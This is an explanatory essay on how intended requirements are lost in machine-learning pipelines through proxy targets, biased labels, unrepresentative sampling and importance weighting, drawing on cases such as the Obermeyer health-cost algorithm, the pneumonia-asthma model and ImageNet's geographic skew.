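# Specification gaps in machine-learning pipelines: how intended requirements are lost in sampling, labelling, training and deployment

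## What is a specification gap, and at which stages can it open?

In machine learning, developers collect past cases, label each with the answer they want, and run a procedure that adjusts a program until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Nobody writes out in full what the program should do, so the requirements reach it indirectly, through a pipeline of choices about what to predict, which examples to collect, how to label them, how to train and test the program, and where to use it. Requirements are the properties that the people responsible for a system want it to have in use. A specification gap is a difference between an intended requirement and what this pipeline enforces or the finished system does.

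Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary engineers. One is building a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects many more pictures of women, until her dataset holds as many women as men, and the detector gets better on women. Her co-worker is training a model to predict how suitable a new job candidate is, using records of candidates rated by human assessors. His model picks out women as suitable much less often than men, so he copies her remedy and collects many more women's records, but the model's behaviour does not change.

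The two models failed in much the same way, but for unrelated reasons. The smile detector's examples included too few women. The hiring model's ratings recorded what assessors thought of the candidates rather than how well qualified the candidates were, so collecting more ratings only added more of the same opinions.

Amazon had a problem close to the second case. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired, to rate applicants' résumés from one to five stars. After several months, the engineers discovered that it marked résumés down for wording such as "women's" in "women's chess club captain". They had wanted it to give strong candidates high ratings, but the data trained it to favour candidates who resembled earlier hires. It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

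### What training optimises

Both engineers were building a *predictor*, a function f that takes a description of a case, x, and returns an answer. The description consists of *features*, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a job application. The *label*, y, is the answer on record for that case, such as "smiling" or four out of five. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) defines supervised learning, the kind discussed here, as using labelled examples to find a function as close as possible to some target function.

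Closeness needs a measure. A *loss*, J, is a number that is small when the predictor's answer agrees with the label and large when it does not; the simplest version is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training looks for the f with the smallest average loss over the *training distribution*, P̂, which is the mix of cases that the examples represent:

minimise E[ J(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) coming from P̂

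where E stands for the average. Developers then run a *held-out test* on examples that come from the same source but that they kept out of training. A good score there shows that the predictor has done more than memorise its examples. People often take it to show a good deal more than that.

A requirement affects the result only if it enters this formula through the features, labels, distribution or loss, or enters training through the family of functions searched and the way the procedure searches them. Even in the easy case of image recognition, as Rudner and Toner point out, the goal in the formula is to make the fewest mistakes on a given set of pictures, which is a proxy for getting any picture right.

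Delseny and colleagues, who come largely from the aircraft, rail and car industries and write about certifying such systems, distinguish several ways for training to fall short. The chosen family of functions may contain nothing close to the target function. The training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best may not be the family's closest member to the target. The search may also stop before it reaches that best-fitting function. Each error is a distance between two functions, and none of these distances measures whether the target was the right one. The hiring engineer could have reduced all of them to zero and still have built a model that predicted his assessors' prejudices.

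### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Software engineers have an older vocabulary for what went wrong. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), and University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from their paper, explains it by way of grammar. A requirement is in the optative mood, the mood of wishes: it describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption is in the indicative mood and describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification is again a wish, but one that engineers can implement directly. The three fit together in a single relation:

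D, S ⊨ R

If domain assumptions D hold, a machine that meets specification S should satisfy requirements R. The requirements concern only the world outside the machine, the environment, which Zave's summary of the paper describes as "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

The chapter *Gathering Requirements* in *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which shows how the relation can fail even without machine learning. The requirement was that the thrust reversers, which help to brake a plane after landing, must never engage in the air. The software could not observe whether the plane was in the air, so the specification relied on sensors. The reversers were to stay blocked unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. The domain assumption was that a plane on the ground would meet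 one of those conditions. In Warsaw in 1993, rain made the wheels aquaplane and wind kept the weight off one landing gear. The software blocked the reversers for several seconds, as specified, and the plane overran the runway. The requirement (R) was sound and the program matched the specification (S), but the domain assumption (D) was false.

Learned systems create problems for both terms on the left of the relation. Kästner's running example, a smartwatch that detects falls and calls for help, shows the problem with S. The hand-written part of the system has a precise specification, which is to call the emergency responder 30 seconds after a "fall detected" signal unless the wearer has pressed a button to indicate that they are fine. The learned part is supposed to report a fall when the sensor readings are similar to those in its training data, but nobody has specified which similarities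 count, so training determines them. Delseny and colleagues make the general point that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of classical software.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses Zave and Jackson's relation as the basis for REAL, a framework for working out and revising the requirements of learned systems. The paper observes that the domain assumptions, D, behind these systems are often implicit, only partly understood, or true of some distributions of cases but not others. A system can then satisfy R under the conditions its developers had in mind but violate it under other conditions, D′, that also fall within its intended use. The held-out test may not reveal this, because a pipeline can return many models that score alike on the test but behave differently elsewhere, which researchers call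 underspecification.

The error in the hiring model is also harder to detect than the one in Warsaw. In Warsaw, the false assumption was separate from the specification, so an investigator could read each and see which was wrong. The hiring engineer also made a false assumption, that ratings track qualification, but his specification came from those ratings. After training, the error is part of S, and there is no independent document against which anyone could check the model and find a bug.

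### Ideal, design and revealed specification

AI safety researchers have drawn a similar distinction. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the first post on the safety research blog of the AI company DeepMind, which Vika announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). Their post sorts safety problems into broad kinds, one of which is specification, and separates specification into three levels. Rudner and Toner explain these levels with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time without the mug or anything else being broken. The *design specification* is what the designer builds into the system. It might be a mathematical expression that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification*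 is what the robot actually does in the real world. Because the design specification in this example uses distance from other objects as a stand-in for avoiding breakage, a robot that put the mug in the right place on time, but set it down hard enough to crack it, would not be penalised.

Researchers disagree about what the design specification includes. Rudner and Toner limit the term to the objective function, the expression that training minimises or maximises. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use it much more broadly. For a system that learns by trial and error from rewards, they include the environment in which it acts, the reward function and the training algorithm. They define misspecification as the gap between the ideal specification and the design specification, a mistake the designer makes in implementing the task.

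The hiring model is a reason to prefer the broad reading. Its objective, like that of nearly every predictor, was to match the labels. That objective contains no identifiable mistake, but it doesn't define a task until someone supplies the labels. Rudner and Toner themselves treat Amazon's tool as a case of misspecification, and its problem also came from the data, in this case résumés. If the data are part of the specification, then whoever chooses and labels them is writing part of it, usually without thinking of it that way.

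A "specification gap" is a mismatch between the ideal and either of the other two levels. Separating the two kinds of mismatch helps determine whether a failure is one of outer alignment, meaning that the training objective failed to capture what the designers intended. However, three levels are too coarse for finding a fault. The hiring model's design specification was wrong, but an engineer couldn't work out what to fix from that alone.

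### The pipeline as a chain of functions

Suresh and Guttag's framework treats the pipeline as a series of mappings, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. In the hiring case, X stands for the characteristics of candidates that bear on the job and Y for their real suitability, neither of which exists in any file.

- **Sampling, s,** picks a development sample of n people from the N people in the target population.
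- **Measurement** has two parts. The function r turns the real characteristics X into recorded features X′, such as the text of an application. The function t turns real suitability Y into a recorded label Y′, the assessor's rating.
- **Learning** produces f_actual, which maps X′ to Y′. The engineer wanted f_ideal, which maps X to Y.
- **Evaluation, k,** computes scores for f_actual on m test cases, which may come from a separate process of collection.
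- **Decision, h,** combines the model's output for a new case with outside information z and yields a real-world decision d. Here h is a recruiter, who looks at the score and at whatever else is on the desk, and invites the candidate or does not.

The chain makes it possible to show why the second engineer's week of collecting was wasted. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that assessors rate men at their true suitability and take b points off for women. Suppose also that the loss is the square of the error, and that the features reveal a candidate's gender, as the chess club did at Amazon. The best predictor under that loss returns the average rating of all candidates with the same features:

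- for a man, f(x′) = E[Y | x′]
- for a woman, f(x′) = E[Y | x′] − b

Neither line contains the sample size n or the share of women in the sample. Adding more records of women brings the trained model closer to the second line, including its penalty. The repair changed s, but every new record from s still had to pass through t.

He would not have detected this with a held-out test if the same assessors had supplied its labels. Those ratings would also have passed through t, so a model that reproduced the penalty would score better than a fair one.

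Suresh and Guttag note that any repair to the sampling function s assumes that r and t, the functions that measure features and labels, are acceptable. The engineer's decision to collect more pictures of women worked because the labels on those pictures were good enough, which she had no particular reason to check. If her annotators had been worse at recognising smiles on women's faces, her fix would have failed as her co-worker's did.

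The framework names six sources of harm. Each has its own place in the chain, and therefore its own kind of repair.

| Source of harm | Place in the chain | What goes wrong | Repair that acts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | X and Y themselves | Accurate data describe a state of affairs that the system should not reproduce | Over- or under-sample on purpose |
| Representation bias | s, or the definition of the target population | The sample holds too few cases of some kind | Collect more of those cases |
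| Measurement bias | r and t | Recorded features or labels differ from what they stand for | Measure or annotate with more care |
| Aggregation bias | f | One model serves groups for whom the same features mean different things | Let the model vary by group, or transform the features |
| Evaluation bias | k and its test data | Test cases or scores pass over part of the use population, the cases the system meets after deployment | Report results by group; build better benchmarks |
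| Deployment bias | h | People use or interpret the output in ways the developers did not plan for | Add checks on use; show the model's uncertainty |

A later revision adds a seventh source, learning bias, for faults in the objective or in the training process that produces f.

Historical bias differs from the other kinds because it can arise when every part of the pipeline works correctly. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have reflected the world accurately. Whether it should do so is a question about R, which measurement cannot answer. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Suresh and Guttag allow that sampling might compensate for historical bias, even though the bias did not arise in sampling. A designer can deliberately draw a sample that differs from the world,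 whereas collecting more data in the usual way would not correct the bias.

The categories overlap, and a single product can have faults in several of them. In Kästner's smartwatch example, the makers might gather training data in one network of senior homes and then sell the watch to people with plush carpets at home, where falls produce different acceleration patterns. This is a fault in s. A wearer embarrassed by a fall might tell the watch that there was none, and if the developers later train on that answer, they have a fault in t. More data from private homes would help with the first fault but not the second. For the second, Kästner suggests changing the interface so that "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now" are separate answers.

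Deployment decisions also change the world from which the next sample is drawn. After a few false alarms, wearers may take the watch off to garden. The developers then receive less reliable data about gardening, the next model raises more false alarms during it, and more people stop wearing the watch.

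## What is lost when a measurable target stands in for the intended one?

Developers must decide what a model should predict before they collect or label any cases. The quantity they care about, such as a patient's need for care, is often not recorded, so they choose a proxy that is. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in such substitutions. Researchers who study how people make decisions with the help of models often measure improvement by agreement with "ground truth" labels, which may themselves be proxies. Guerdan found that only a small fraction of experiments in this field examined anything related to this problem.

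### Predicting cost to find need

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to identify the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, along with records of what later happened to the patients. Outsiders seldom get to see all of these together.

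The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above the 55th. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and as no other race or ethnicity.

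The researchers compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients at any given score.

The tool did, however, predict cost accurately. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, and the two groups' costs were about as close at other scores. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and patients' dealings with doctors, including distrust and discrimination.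 Whatever the causes, a better prediction of cost would have kept the bias, because costs differed between equally sick Black and White patients.

In a simulation, researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but no retrained model achieved that figure, and the swap required knowing how sick each patient turned out to be.

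To see the effect of changing the target, they trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same procedure and varying only the label. The table describes the patients each predictor ranked in its top 3%.

| Label used in training | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
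| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three predictors performed reasonably well on one another's targets, so comparing their overall scores would have given little warning that the choice of target mattered this much. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have passed cost as reliable and well measured.

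Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The tool's maker repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the pipeline. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

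### What happened to such tools afterwards

New York's regulators identified the tool as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own diagnosis-based risk models and reported no sign of racial bias by the equal-score definition. I would not rely on that finding, because the company was assessing its own products.

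*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of fault in another medical tool, an early and influential heart-risk score. The score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which Black people have at higher rates, so doctors who read it as a measure of general cardiovascular risk could underestimate the danger to Black patients. A later score also left out heart failure, but its successor included it.

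Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a bad target before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity and tests it on the choice of total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions as the label. AEquity needed only a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased label. But it can only compare labels that someone has thought to collect.

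A US federal rule under the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by AI-based clinical decision tools and required compliance by May 2025, but *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) describes political uncertainty about the rule's enforcement.

### The right outcome under the wrong conditions

Even when a record correctly measures the right kind of thing, rather than substituting cost for need, it may not tell decision-makers what they want to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this *target specification bias*, a mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and as the labels represent it. It commonly arises because decision-makers want to know a counterfactual outcome, what would happen under conditions they specify,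 while records contain only what actually happened.

Tal's main example is a mid-1990s project recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. But a simpler system that produced readable rules, trained on the same kind of data, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

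Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the prediction of low risk would have sent these patients home, and without hospital care their risk of dying would have been much higher.

A little probability shows where the error comes from. For a patient with features x, a model trained on recorded deaths estimates

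P(death | x) = Σ P(death | x, care i) × P(care i | x)

where the sum runs over the kinds of care i that a patient might receive. The last factor describes what doctors used to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home and 6% in intensive care, and that doctors send all of them to intensive care. The records then show a risk of 6%, well below the 11% of patients who died in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues used. The model is right about the past, but the doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs the 20%. No asthmatic in these imaginary records stayed at home, so the records do not contain that number at all.

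The relevant counterfactual depends on the decision. Tal defines the pneumonia target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. For admission, a hospital would ideally compare each patient's risk at home and on the ward, since someone with a high risk in both places gains little from a bed. The care-management programmes had the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assumed the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which let them make a simpler prediction instead of estimating a programme's effect. Replacing cost with illness corrected the proxy but left that assumption in place.

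Tal considers the reply that machine learning was never meant to predict counterfactuals, and that a model is accurate if it matches reliable labels on new cases. This seems right about the model, but it does not settle whether a doctor should use it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the same pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, so the recorded outcome is their intended target.

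The 1990s team knew of ways to correct the neural network for asthma, but they kept it away from patients because they worried about similar errors they had not found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients to train a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and a few pairs of features. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but an expert could delete or redraw that contribution. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but could not confirm it from the data alone.

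### Accurate records of an unequal world

In Suresh and Guttag's framework, historical bias arises when data accurately describe a world that the system should not reproduce. They point out that even a perfect measure of crime might reflect the historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

One lung-cancer screening model that Coots and colleagues discuss predicts how many years of life a person would gain from being screened. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy than White Americans, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and geography. The model could therefore give a Black smoker lower priority than a White smoker with the same chance of cancer, because the Black smoker has fewer expected years to save. Coots and colleagues discuss this as a risk of label bias, in which the label mismeasures the true outcome, but the years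 may be counted correctly. The objection is that a shorter life expectancy, itself a product of disadvantage, should not weaken someone's claim to screening.

Such a problem can be addressed in two places, and researchers disagree about which is better. Tal would write fairness into the definition of the target. For example, American doctors typically diagnose skin cancer at a later stage in Black patients than in White patients, so Tal would define the target as the diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnosis were equally reliable for both groups. On this view, correcting for the disparity makes the model more accurate, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

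Coots and colleagues would keep estimates of a patient's condition accurate and openly debate the decisions based on them. Older equations for kidney function, for example, included race and gave Black patients higher estimates than otherwise similar White patients, which lowered Black patients' priority for transplants. Many hospitals responded by using the White estimate for everyone. That typically understates how well Black patients' kidneys work, and because doctors also use the estimate to diagnose disease and choose drugs, the error can lead to overtreatment.

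Tal's approach works best where unequal practice has hidden a fact about the patient, such as whether a lesion is cancerous. It is less suited to kidney function, because safe treatment depends on how well the kidneys work now, whatever the cause. Policymakers who want to distribute transplants more equally can change the allocation rule without changing the estimate of kidney function.

### When is a proxy harmless?

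Tal accepts that, in a broad sense, all measurement and all supervised learning use proxies. Nobody can directly observe need or risk under equal care, so a warning against proxies would seem to condemn all of machine learning. But a proxy can be reliable, as a kitchen scale shows. Its makers calibrate it against a metal weight, which a long chain of approximations connects to the physical constants that define the kilogram. The scale works because the links in that chain are stable and well understood.

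So the useful question is how the proxy's error behaves. Let Y be the intended outcome, Y′ the recorded one, and ε = Y′ − Y the error. A model that minimises squared error on the record approaches

E[Y′ | x] = E[Y | x] + E[ε | x]

If the error is independent of the features, the last term is the same for everyone. Every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking does not change, so a programme with a fixed number of places selects the same people. Random error of this kind slows learning, but more data will average it out. A constant shift can still do harm when the decision uses an absolute threshold, such as recommending lung screening to everyone whose risk exceeds 2%.

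When the error varies with the features, as it did in the hiring model's ratings, it raises some people in the ranking and lowers others, and more data does not help. The same thing happened with cost. The tool did not receive patients' race, but it received their past spending and use of care, which reflected the same unequal access.

Even a systematic error matters only as far as it changes decisions. Coots and colleagues compared two diabetes models, one that used race and one that did not. The model without race underestimated the risk of Asian patients and overestimated that of White patients, yet the two models gave 94% of people the same screening recommendation. Using race increased the overall benefit by only 0.2% on a simplified cost-benefit measure, because most people whose recommendation changed were near the point where screening is barely worthwhile. The error in this case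 came from a missing feature, but the same reasoning applies to a proxy target.

When a model is trained on a bad proxy, adding seemingly useful information can also make it worse at predicting the intended target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider tools that predict arrest in place of crime. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, although one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person in the more heavily policed one has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. But heavy policing also makes a future arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its prediction of arrest and worsens its prediction of crime.

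Their theorem makes the trade-off exact. Let G be the amount by which an extra feature reduces the average squared error on the proxy. Let C be the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome, among people who are alike on the other features. Adding the feature then changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

G − 2C

The feature helps only if C is more than half of G. If the fuller prediction moves in the opposite direction from the true outcome, C is negative, and every improvement on the proxy makes the real prediction worse. A held-out test that uses arrests can measure G but not C. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could not observe C either, so when they applied the idea to 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate who went on to offend, under a range of assumptions about neighbourhood and crime. Deciding whether a proxy is harmless therefore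 requires a theory of how the records were produced.

### Remedies from the science of measurement

Tal looks for such a theory in metrology, the science of measurement, which keeps the definition of a quantity separate from any device that measures it. The official second is a fixed number of periods of radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory can fully achieve this, so metrologists treat even the best atomic clocks as slightly wrong. They study how each clock departs from the definition, for example by varying the density of its caesium atoms and predicting how it would run at zero density. They include the remaining doubt in the clock's stated uncertainty. When they calibrate a less accurate clock against it, they also account for the reference clock's errors, whereas machine-learning developers usually score a model as if the test labels were the truth.

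For prediction, Tal recommends that developers ask what their labels record, what they were intended to record, and how that differs from what decision-makers want to know. Developers and decision-makers should then state which conditions they are holding equal when they define the target, and test hypotheses about how actual practice departs from those conditions. They should report accuracy against that target, with a margin of uncertainty. A pneumonia team following this advice would have specified what care to assume when predicting the risk of death, and asked doctors which patients usually received different care.

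Defining the target takes judgement. Tal notes that it makes little sense to allocate care to asthmatic children by the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Patients, doctors, administrators and insurers may also want different targets, in which case Tal recommends consulting all of them about what the prediction is for.

The comparison with clocks is weakest in the medical cases where it would be most useful. Physicists can vary the density of caesium atoms, but a hospital cannot withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to see how many die. Developers therefore have to rely on causal models, whose assumptions may not be testable with the data, and on doctors to recognise suspicious patterns.

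## How does the choice of examples change what is learned?

Even when a team has picked the right target and recorded it accurately, its model can go wrong because of which cases the team collected. Suresh and Guttag list some ordinary ways this happens. A dataset gathered through a smartphone app will include too few older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Data from Boston may not describe Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Medical records for a condition may cover only the patients someone thought ill enough to send for screening.

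These faults differ in how much reweighting can help. The app data contain some older people, so a developer can give those few more weight. The Boston data contain nobody from Indianapolis, so there is nobody to give more weight to. In the screening records, whether a patient appears depends on how ill they seemed, which is close to what the model is supposed to predict. Weights help there only under assumptions that often fail.

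### Two averages

Let P be the distribution that the examples come from (the P̂ of the training formula) and Q the distribution of cases that the system will meet in use. A model f has an expected loss under each:

R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) J(f(x), y)

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) J(f(x), y)

where the sums run over all possible cases. Training and held-out tests both work with R_P, while the people who will rely on the system care about R_Q.

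Take an invented model that errs on 4% of cases from group A and 30% of cases from group B. The sample is 95% A and 5% B, but the use population is 70% A and 30% B. The average error is then

- in the sample: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%
- in use: 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 30% = 11.8%

A bigger held-out test from the same source would only pin down the 5.3% more exactly.

*Importance weighting* recovers the second figure from the first sample. Multiply and divide each term of R_Q by P(x, y):

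R_Q(f) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × J(f(x), y)

This is again an average over the sampled distribution, but with each example weighted by Q/P. An example from group A gets a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and one from group B gets 0.30/0.05, or 6. The weighted error in the sample is 0.95 × 0.74 × 4% + 0.05 × 6 × 30%, or 11.8%.

The calculation assumes that the members of group B in the sample resemble those in the use population. If the sample contains mostly young members of B and the system will serve mostly old ones, weights based on group alone give the wrong answer, and the developers would need weights that also account for age.

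### What weights cost, and when they change the model

In a sample of 1,000, the 50 examples from group B now carry 30% of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is about 430 here, so the weighted sample gives roughly the precision of 430 equally weighted examples.

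Developers can find the weights by simple division when there are two groups of known size, but with hundreds of features they have to estimate them. They often do this by training a classifier to tell sampled cases from use cases and converting its probabilities into ratios. *Mandoline* (2021) shows how this goes wrong when the two distributions barely overlap: the few sampled examples that look like use cases get very large weights, and the effective sample size falls sharply. In a synthetic test with very little overlap, the weighted estimate was further from the truth than the unweighted one.

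Estimating the weights also requires some data from the population the model will be used on. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) assumes a labelled set from this population that is much smaller than the training set. The paper notes that if this set were large, one could simply train on it.

Developers can use the weights in the training loss as well as to correct a score, but whether this changes the model depends on what the model can represent. Suppose the right answer averages 10 in group A and 20 in group B, and the loss is the squared error. If the model must give everyone the same answer, it learns 10.5 from the 95/5 sample and 13 after reweighting. If it can give each group its own answer, it learns 10 and 20 with or without the weights, and weighting only makes its estimates noisier.

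Weighting training examples to correct for covariate shift helps when the family of models does not contain the true relationship, but ordinary fitting is more efficient when it does. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces this distinction to Shimodaira (2000). In its own model, the paper finds bias from ignoring a shift that matters and extra error from correcting for one that does not.

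Weighting can lose its effect in large neural networks, because they can often fit every training example. Once the loss on an example is close to zero, six times that loss is also close to zero, so the weight has little effect on further training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports this pattern in a small set of experiments. On synthetic data, weights moved the boundary between two classes early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, weighting the loss made no visible difference to networks trained on classes of unequal size. Weighting also made little difference when the mix of images changed between training and testing, though the paper notes that its datasets may have been unsuitable for that question. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer with a large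 network and too few examples from group B can use weights to find out how bad the problem is, but will probably have to collect more examples to fix it.

### A representative sample can still fail a small group

If the use population is also 95% A and 5% B, then P equals Q, every weight is 1, and a statistician would find no selection bias. Suresh and Guttag point out that the model will still probably be less robust for group B.

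Part of the reason is that, out of 1,000 training examples, 950 come from A and only 50 from B, which may be too few for the model to learn the patterns that matter in B.

Minimising the average error also does harm when one model cannot serve both groups well. Cutting the error on A by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, and raising the error on B by 19 points raises it by the same amount. A procedure that minimises the average will therefore favour any change that adds less than 19 points to the error on B for each point it removes from the error on A, and the held-out score will improve.

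If the people responsible want the model to work for everyone, average loss misstates their goal, even if the sample is representative. They can over-sample group B and report each group's error separately. A sample split evenly between the groups will give the wrong overall error unless examples from A are weighted by 1.9 and those from B by 0.1.

### Cases that are missing altogether

If the sample contains nobody from group B, the weight for B is 0.30/0, which is undefined. The held-out test error is 4% however the model performs on B. In the 70/30 use population, the real error is 2.8% plus 0.3 times the error on B, so it could be anywhere from 2.8% to 32.8%, and the sample has no data to narrow that range.

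*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) sorts distribution shifts by *support*, the set of cases that can occur. The training and use supports may match exactly, the training support may be wider, the use support may be wider, or the two may partly overlap. Ordinary weighting works in the first two situations, where the training data cover everything that can occur in use. The paper describes the last two as more common nowadays and less studied. Its method takes a small labelled set from the use population and splits it according to whether each case resembles the training data. It then applies weighting to the familiar part and trains directly on the unfamiliar part. The method therefore still needs labelled examples of whatever the original sample left out, but it makes good use of a few.

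In practice, an under-represented group can be almost absent from a dataset. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers long used to train and compare image classifiers, is the standard example. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of its images came from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 2.1% came from India and 1% from China. They report that Shankar and colleagues (2017) found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse in several categories, such as "bridegroom", on images from countries like Pakistan and India than on Western ones.

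India has roughly 18% of the world's people, so a developer who wanted to serve the world in proportion to population would give each Indian image a weight between 8 and 9. That sounds manageable until one looks at a single category. Two per cent of 1.2 million is about 25,000 photographs, and spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 categories they come to 25 each. Twenty-five pictures cannot cover the ways that Indian bridegrooms dress, and a weight of 8 adds no new ones. (Annotators' agreement also affected which photographs stayed in the collection, but that is a matter of labelling.)

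These figures cover one dataset and classifiers from 2017. They do not measure how today's image models, which train on far larger collections, perform in Pakistan or India.

### Choosing examples without a stated population

Weights of 6 or 8 can be calculated only if somebody has written down Q. Nobody had to do this for ImageNet, because researchers built it as a general resource. One might expect people who build safety-critical products to do it.

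*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners about how they choose training data. Most worked for companies in fields such as driver assistance, automatic driving and telecommunications, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. Four reported a lack of guidelines or processes for selecting data. Selection often followed "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented.

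Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data and criteria for when a dataset was complete. The requirements they did have were too vague to guide the work. One interviewee cited a requirement that images shall contain a road, which doesn't specify what kind of road. Another had a requirement to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked, "What does that mean?" A third wanted proportions: "How much in rainy conditions, and how much should be in snowy situations?"

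Answering that last question means specifying Q, starting with where and when the cars will drive. Engineers call this the operational design domain, and three interviewees said that it was itself uncertain. Heyn and colleagues also report that the design domain sometimes depends on what data are available, when it should instead determine which data are collected. If a team describes its use population by looking at its training set, it makes P and Q equal by definition, so comparing them cannot reveal a gap.

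Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing learned models. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, specifies how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable, but one principal engineer noted that it sets no such limit for software. A requirements engineer added that it does not cover whether data are representative.

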